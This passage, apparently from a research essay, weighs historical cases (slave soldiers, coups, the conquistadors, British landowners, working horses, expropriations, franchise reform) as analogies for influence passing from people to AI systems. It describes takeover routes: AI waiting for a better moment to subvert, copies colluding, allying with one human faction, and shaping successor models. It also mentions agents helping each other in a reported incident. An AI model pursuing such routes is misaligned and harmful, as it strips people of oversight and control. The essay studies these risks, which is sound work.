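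Pipes is a better starting point because he listed seventeen major Muslim dynasties without choosing them for how they ended. All but one used slave soldiers. By his account, slaves came to dominate several of them, including the Abbasid government in Baghdad, but only the Ayyubids of Egypt ended when their slave soldiers took the throne. He also reports that slave soldiers often served faithfully for long periods. History Today's *Masters and Mamluks* retells a story from a ninth-century civil war in which a defeated commander urged his slaves to save themselves, but they chose to attack and die with him. Pipes's list has its own bias, because he picked the largest and longest-lasting dynasties, and a dynasty that fell to its own soldiers after twenty years would have been unlikely to appear on it.

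The count of modern coups is rougher but more complete. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) recorded 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The world's countries had roughly 8,500 combined years of government in that period, so a coup succeeded in about 2.7% of those years. If every country faced that risk each year, more than half would have a successful coup within thirty years. But some countries had many coups and others had none, which suggests institutions make a large difference.

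These counts weaken Armstrong's claim in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that agents betray their principals "to the utmost" when they can get away with it. William Marshal became regent of England in 1216 for the nine-year-old Henry III, while a French prince held London with the support of many barons. Marshal commanded the king's forces and could have made a deal for himself, but he won the war and left Henry on the throne. The servants in all these cases had the opportunity to betray their masters, but whether they did also depended on what they wanted.

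Counting recorded cases can also understate how often servants took power. A servant who rules quietly through a contented master leaves no coup to record, so historians may never notice. Even a biased list can show that something is possible. The fall of the Ayyubids shows that careful training for loyalty doesn't always protect the trainer's heirs.

### How machines differ from these servants

Human servants wanted most of the same things as their masters. When Pippin took the crown, ordinary Franks kept their church, their laws and their harvests, and many would hardly have noticed. Displacement would be worse if the servants' aims differed more, as the East India Company's conduct during the Bengal famine suggests. But this difference affects how bad a transfer would be more than how likely it is. It may even make a transfer less likely, because ambitious nobles usually wanted thrones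 for themselves and their sons, while a machine may not care about status or have heirs to promote.

Masters often got another chance because their servants died. Charles Martel's death in 741 weakened his family enough that it needed a king again, and Mahmud II had eighteen years to fill vacancies with his own supporters. Software doesn't age, so people couldn't simply outlive it, but they do replace AI models every few months, far more often than any sultan could replace his army. Replacement helps only if people can tell what was wrong with the old model and if the old model doesn't shape the new one. The second condition is becoming harder to meet as AI does more of the building of AI.

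Rulers also relied on rivalries among their servants. According to Pipes, the Safavid shahs of Iran used slave soldiers to balance the tribal troops who had brought them to power. Copies of one AI model may be much harder to divide, which would make a transfer of influence more likely. But copying also allows testers to put the same model through a thousand staged rebellions to see what it would do, which no ruler could have done with an officer.

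Mahmud's method depended on gunners whose interests differed from those of the janissaries. AI systems trained similarly to the ones people wanted to remove would be much less dependable than those gunners.

It is unclear whether the ability to inspect AI systems gives people an advantage over earlier masters. Developers can read an AI's messages and much of its written reasoning, and can study its internal workings to some extent, while the directors in London had only their employees' letters. But a record protects people only if somebody understands it and acts on it in time. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that new terms for AI scheming, such as "deferred subversion", describe problems that economists had already defined. Agents that wait for a better moment are an old problem, since servants who seized power had records of good service until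 then.

The mamluks resemble AI systems most closely in how they were trained. Their owners chose young recruits, controlled what they learned and tried to make loyalty part of their character. AI developers control far more of the training process, and can repeat it when they dislike the result. But the mamluks' bond with one another, which made them effective in battle, also gave them partners in a revolt. Something similar may have happened with the OpenAI agents that helped each other during the Hugging Face incident. Developers also have to decide whom a system should obey when its first master is gone. If it is loyal to a founder, his successors could end up in Turan Shah's position. Making it loyal to an office instead would require it to recognise who rightfully holds that office.

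An AI system might not need formal titles and could leave them with people indefinitely, as the shoguns did with the emperors. The Japanese court's formal authority became useful again in 1868 because two domains outside the shogun's control had soldiers willing to fight in its name. If AI systems did all the fighting, people might keep their titles just as long but have no soldiers who could fight for them.

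## Historical precedents: peoples, classes and owners who lost their place

Many people have lost influence to others who never worked for them. Foreign soldiers overthrew the Aztec and Inca rulers, cheap American wheat ruined many English landlords, and Victorian politicians gave the vote to people who later taxed the rich. Some of those who lost influence stayed comfortable for generations, and others lost everything.

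### Conquest by small forces

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offers three counterexamples to the argument that an AI could seize power only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and little more than two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, took ports around the Indian Ocean from rulers who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

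None of the three had overwhelming technology. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth kind, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he arrived, and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered the country. He concludes that a modest lead in technology can be enough for conquest if the attackers also have more experience of war and diplomacy.

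Kokotajlo answers the objection that three lucky conquerors prove little by noting that they came from the same corner of Europe within thirty years, and that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell. Some expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent against Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never fully closed the Red Sea to rival traders.

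Many readers objected that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico with Narváez's force in 1520 and killed the new Aztec emperor before the final siege. Kokotajlo answers that Cortés had already taken the previous emperor hostage by then, that smallpox killed his allies as well, and that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. This answer is weaker for Peru, where an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro came. Their deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

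The Spaniards' local allies are a bigger problem for the argument. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many from cities that resented Aztec rule. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000. A commenter on Kokotajlo's work cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to say that rival native peoples sought allies against one another. The commenter adds that the Spaniards at first left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through them.

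If the allies were decisive, Cortés joined one side of a fairly even war and took most of the gains, rather than defeating an empire thousands of times the size of his force. Kokotajlo's own account allows for this. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as persuading people to obey you, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. If every victory doubled his army, a leader with 500 men would have 128,000 after eight victories.

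For AI, this makes human quarrels more important and superior technology less so. An AI that helped one country defeat another might end up with real authority over the winners without fighting humanity as a whole. People could defend themselves by refusing to ally with the AI, which would then have to rely on its own strength, but such a refusal is hard to organise. The people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's main allies, had good reasons to want the Aztecs gone, and they had no experience of what Spaniards did after a victory.

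The Spaniards' native allies might have turned on them in 1521, but this became harder each year as settlers arrived from Spain and epidemics killed the native population. An AI that could copy itself would also gain from delay.

Winter's *Conquest* recounts the priest Bartolomé de Las Casas's descriptions of massacres by both Cortés and Pizarro. Estimates of deaths differ widely, but central Mexico may have lost more than four fifths of its people within a century, mostly to disease. The Spanish crown gave Tlaxcala privileges, but its people still died of smallpox. The damage around the Indian Ocean was more limited. Albuquerque's men killed thousands of Muslims at Goa in 1510, but the large inland states survived, unlike those the East India Company later conquered.

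### British landowners

A class can also lose its place because what it owns becomes less important. The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up more than half of Britain's national wealth in 1700 and less than a tenth by 1910. Landowners grew richer for most of that time, but their share of the wealth fell because the value of houses, factories, railways and foreign investments grew faster. This was relative disempowerment, as in the growth-rate example.

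From the late 1870s many landowners became poorer as well. Railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies, and the price of British wheat fell from about 57 shillings a quarter (roughly 220 kilograms) in 1877 to 23 shillings in 1894. Wheat farmers couldn't pay their old rents, but landowners still had mortgages to pay.

British landowners' political power lasted longer than their economic importance. In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and Lord Salisbury, a marquess with large estates, was prime minister until 1902. In 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to block most laws. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919.

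Many landowning families stayed rich all the same. The Grosvenors owned fields on the edge of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and their head, the Duke of Westminster, is still one of the richest people in Britain. Other families sold land and bought shares. Those with nothing but wheat fields and debts did worst. During the twentieth century, owners demolished more than a thousand country houses they could no longer afford or didn't want anymore.

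This is probably the most encouraging precedent for people who expect to live on their investments after machines take over the work. But the landowners had decades to move their money, under laws they had largely written. They also lost their place to people who wanted to be like them. Victorian manufacturers bought country estates, accepted titles and sent their sons to the same schools. An AI system with alien values would not have that reason to treat the old owners kindly.

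In Ireland, the old owners had less in common with everyone else. Most large landlords were Protestants in a mainly Catholic country, and many of their tenants regarded them as foreigners. Tenants organised rent strikes from 1879. From 1903 the British government lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a 12% bonus for selling. During the fighting of 1919 to 1923, arsonists burned more than 250 country houses. Most landlords had money to live on afterwards, but they owed much of it to a friendly government in Britain. People who lost their place to AI systems might have nobody outside to compensate them.

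### Working horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that new technology might reduce the need for workers, just as tractors had reduced the need for horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

A farmer kept a horse only while its work was worth more than its keep. Suppose a horse cost $100 a year to feed and stable, and a tractor could do the same work for $150. The farmer would keep the horse. Once tractors cost $80, the horse could compete only by living on less than $80, and a horse can't choose to eat less. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland also went to growing feed for horses and mules, and farmers who bought tractors could use that land to grow crops to sell. Farmers bred fewer horses and sent many of the old ones to slaughter.

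The comparison between horses and people fails because horses own nothing. A farm worker replaced by a tractor loses his wage, but if he has shares in the tractor company, he gains a dividend. He can also vote for a government that will support him, whereas horses had no claim on the wealth that tractors created. Horses also had little influence to lose, because farms had always served farmers' purposes.

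The comparison with horses fits a person better if she has no savings and lives under a government that ignores its citizens, because her labour is then all she has to bargain with. It would fit everyone else better if courts stopped enforcing their property rights or officials stopped counting their votes. What happened to horses therefore illustrates what those protections have to prevent, but it is poor evidence that they will fail.

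The number of horses in America has since recovered to around 7 million, because people enjoy riding and looking after them. Many of these horses have easier lives than plough horses did because their owners are fond of them. An AI system might or might not feel such affection for people.

### How long owners keep their property

AI Impacts suggested using past expropriations to judge whether people could keep their investments while living alongside much faster minds. It gave no data, but historians and economists have studied several kinds of upheaval.

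Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, thought that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had only a small and unpredictable effect on today's world, though he expected AI to change this. The longest study of the question covers almost six centuries. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) matched the surnames in a 1427 tax survey of Florence with those of the city's taxpayers in 2011. The roughly 800 surnames that matched covered 52,000 modern taxpayers.

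People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than people whose surname was at the 10th percentile. The gap in property was about 12%. Barone and Mocetti estimate an *elasticity* of about 0.04 for earnings, which means that descendants earned about 0.04% more for each 1% more that their ancestors earned. The elasticity for property was between 0.02 and 0.03, so if one ancestor owned a thousand times as much as another, his descendants would have about 15% to 23% more property today.

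That advantage is small, but it is larger than one would expect. If each generation passed on half of its advantage, only a millionth would remain after twenty generations. Each would have had to pass on about 85% to leave an elasticity of 0.04. Barone and Mocetti found that mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century than it is now, which might explain part of the difference.

A shared surname doesn't prove descent, and people with Florentine names may have moved to the city later. These false matches should make the estimates too low. Random reshuffling of the surnames produced an effect as large as the real one less than 1% of the time, so the link is unlikely to be chance. Barone and Mocetti could study only families that survived and stayed, which is a harder problem. They found descendants for slightly less than half of the surnames in the 1427 survey, although the missing families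 hadn't been noticeably richer or poorer than the others.

The Florentine results support the word "small" in Christiano's claim more than the word "unpredictable". They also overstate how much influence lasted, at least in the sense that concerned him, because a wool merchant's heirs use his money for their own purposes.

Revolutions destroy fortunes much faster. China's communists took the land of the rural elite around 1950, and the Cultural Revolution later attacked the old elite's remaining advantages. Alberto Alesina and colleagues (2020) nevertheless found that the grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite earned about 16% more than other people and had more schooling. Families that lost their property still seem to have passed on habits and attitudes that helped their children succeed. Such an inheritance would help people less if AI did most of the work, because human skill and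 hard work would be worth much less.

The form of an owner's wealth also matters, as owners with a stake in the new economy have done better than those who held promises from the government. German inflation made savings in government bonds worthless by the end of 1923, while people who owned houses or factories kept real assets. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) reports that South Korea's 1949 land reform redistributed half of the country's farmland and that Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Korean landlords received bonds, and wartime inflation destroyed most of their value. Taiwanese landlords received part of their compensation in shares of state companies, and a few families built business empires from them.

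Foreign companies may be the closest precedent for human owners in an economy run by machines. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted more than 500 acts in which developing countries forced foreign owners to give up property between 1960 and 1976. The economist Raymond Vernon had already described how a foreign company's bargaining position weakens over time. A government needs the company to find the oil and build the wells, so it offers generous terms. Once the wells are running and local engineers have learned to manage them, the company has less to offer, and it could lose the wells it built. Human investors could be in the same position once they had paid for the machines.

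How far such cases apply to AI depends on whether the risk to owners grows with time or with the amount of change. An owner with a 1% chance of losing her property in each ordinary year has a 74% chance of keeping it for thirty years. If the risk grows with change, and AI packed ten years of change into each year, her chance would drop to about 5%. Large expropriations have tended to follow wars, revolutions and new governments, which suggests that the amount of change matters more. But change needn't be dangerous to owners. Britain changed enormously between 1760 and 1860, and most of its property owners kept what they had.

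### Sharing the vote

The British elite also gave away some of its power by law. Landowners and their relatives still dominated Parliament when it extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. People might one day choose to give political rights to AI systems, and these reforms are the nearest precedent.

Acemoglu and Robinson asked why rich people would give votes to poor people who would probably use them to raise taxes. They argued that the rich feared revolution and couldn't credibly promise to keep paying the poor. Poor people can threaten a revolution only in certain years, for instance during a slump, so everyone knows that any payments offered then will stop when the danger passes. Giving poor people the vote makes future payments believable because they still have it after the danger passes.

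A small example shows how this works. Suppose that taxing the rich would bring the poor 1 unit a year, that they value each year's money at 95% of the previous year's, and that a revolution would be worth 10 units to them in total. The vote is worth 20 units, because it brings the payment every year. If the elite keeps power and pays only when revolution threatens, its offer is worth

1 + 19q,

where q is the chance of a threat in any future year. When q is 0.1, the offer is worth 2.9, and only the vote will prevent a revolution. When q is 0.8, the offer is worth 16.2, and the elite can keep power by paying. A well-organised working class may therefore get welfare payments instead of votes that matter. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and an early welfare state, but no real parliamentary government until 1919.

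The evidence that fear of revolution led to the extension of the vote is mixed. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, as saying he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Grey meant a drastic change to the electoral system, such as votes for all men, rather than an uprising. Osborne also shows that the quotation joins remarks from two occasions.

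Better evidence comes from the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines and burned hayricks. Aidt and Franck (2015) found that voters who had seen the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. That election mattered because the House of Commons had passed an earlier version of the reform bill by a single vote, and it passed the next version by 136. In a separate analysis, Aidt and Franck found that violence did not affect how members of Parliament then voted on the bill, but petitions, meetings and peaceful demonstrations did.

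Historians also disagree about why the 1867 reform passed. Acemoglu and Robinson point to riots in Hyde Park the year before. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, notes that many writers have called its passage an accident, and she emphasises manoeuvres within Parliament. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli first opposed a Liberal bill as too generous and then passed a more radical one. He may have hoped the new voters would reward his party, but it lost the next election. Fear, rivalry and miscalculation probably all contributed to the reform.

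Britain's old elite did well for a long time after sharing the vote. The 1832 reform left the electorate at about 813,000 of some 24 million people. The 1867 reform raised it from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and the 1884 reform roughly doubled it. *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy* (Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle, 2014) found no sign that the 1867 reform reduced the aristocracy's political role. Taxes did rise, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and helped pay for pensions and unemployment insurance. But rich people kept most of their property, and many benefited from a healthier and better educated workforce.

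They had less success controlling where the process stopped. According to a review of *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867*, members of Parliament wanted the 1867 reform to be a "resting place", based on a principle that would let them refuse further demands. The settlement lasted seventeen years, as each new group of voters gave politicians a reason to court the next, and nobody could easily take the vote away again.

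A similar process could move much faster with AI. The British electorate grew by acts of Parliament, and the new voters were people who needed food, schools and police like everyone else. AI Impacts points out that giving each agent a vote may be unstable if anyone with enough resources can quickly create more agents. A party short of votes could run more copies of its supporters.

The table compares what happened in each case. The last column describes how much the world the winners wanted differed from the one the losers wanted, because this is where the precedents least resemble a transfer of influence to AI systems.

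| Case | Route | Did the losers keep their welfare? | Did the winners' values differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aztec and Inca empires | Seizure with local allies | No, though some allies and nobles kept privileges | Yes, especially in religion, but the Spaniards wanted living subjects |
| Indian Ocean ports | Seizure | Many in the ports did not, but large inland states survived | Yes, in religion, though both sides wanted trade |
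| British landowners | Loss of economic importance | Mostly | Little |
| Irish landlords | Loss of importance, then pressure to sell | Mostly, with British money | More, in religion and nationality |
| American working horses | Replacement of labour | No, though most of today's horses have easier lives | The same owners stayed in charge |
| Rich families of Florence | Slow loss of inherited wealth | Probably, and a small advantage remains | They changed a little with each generation |
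| China's old elite | Expropriation | No, though their grandchildren did better than average | Yes, about property and class |
| Korean and Taiwanese landlords | Expropriation with compensation | It depended on what they received | Somewhat, about who should own land |
| German savers | Inflation | Often not, if they held bonds | Little |
| Foreign companies | Expropriation once governments needed them less | Often, if they had property elsewhere | Somewhat, about who should profit |
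| British elite after 1832 | Sharing the vote | Yes, with higher taxes | Somewhat, about taxes and welfare |
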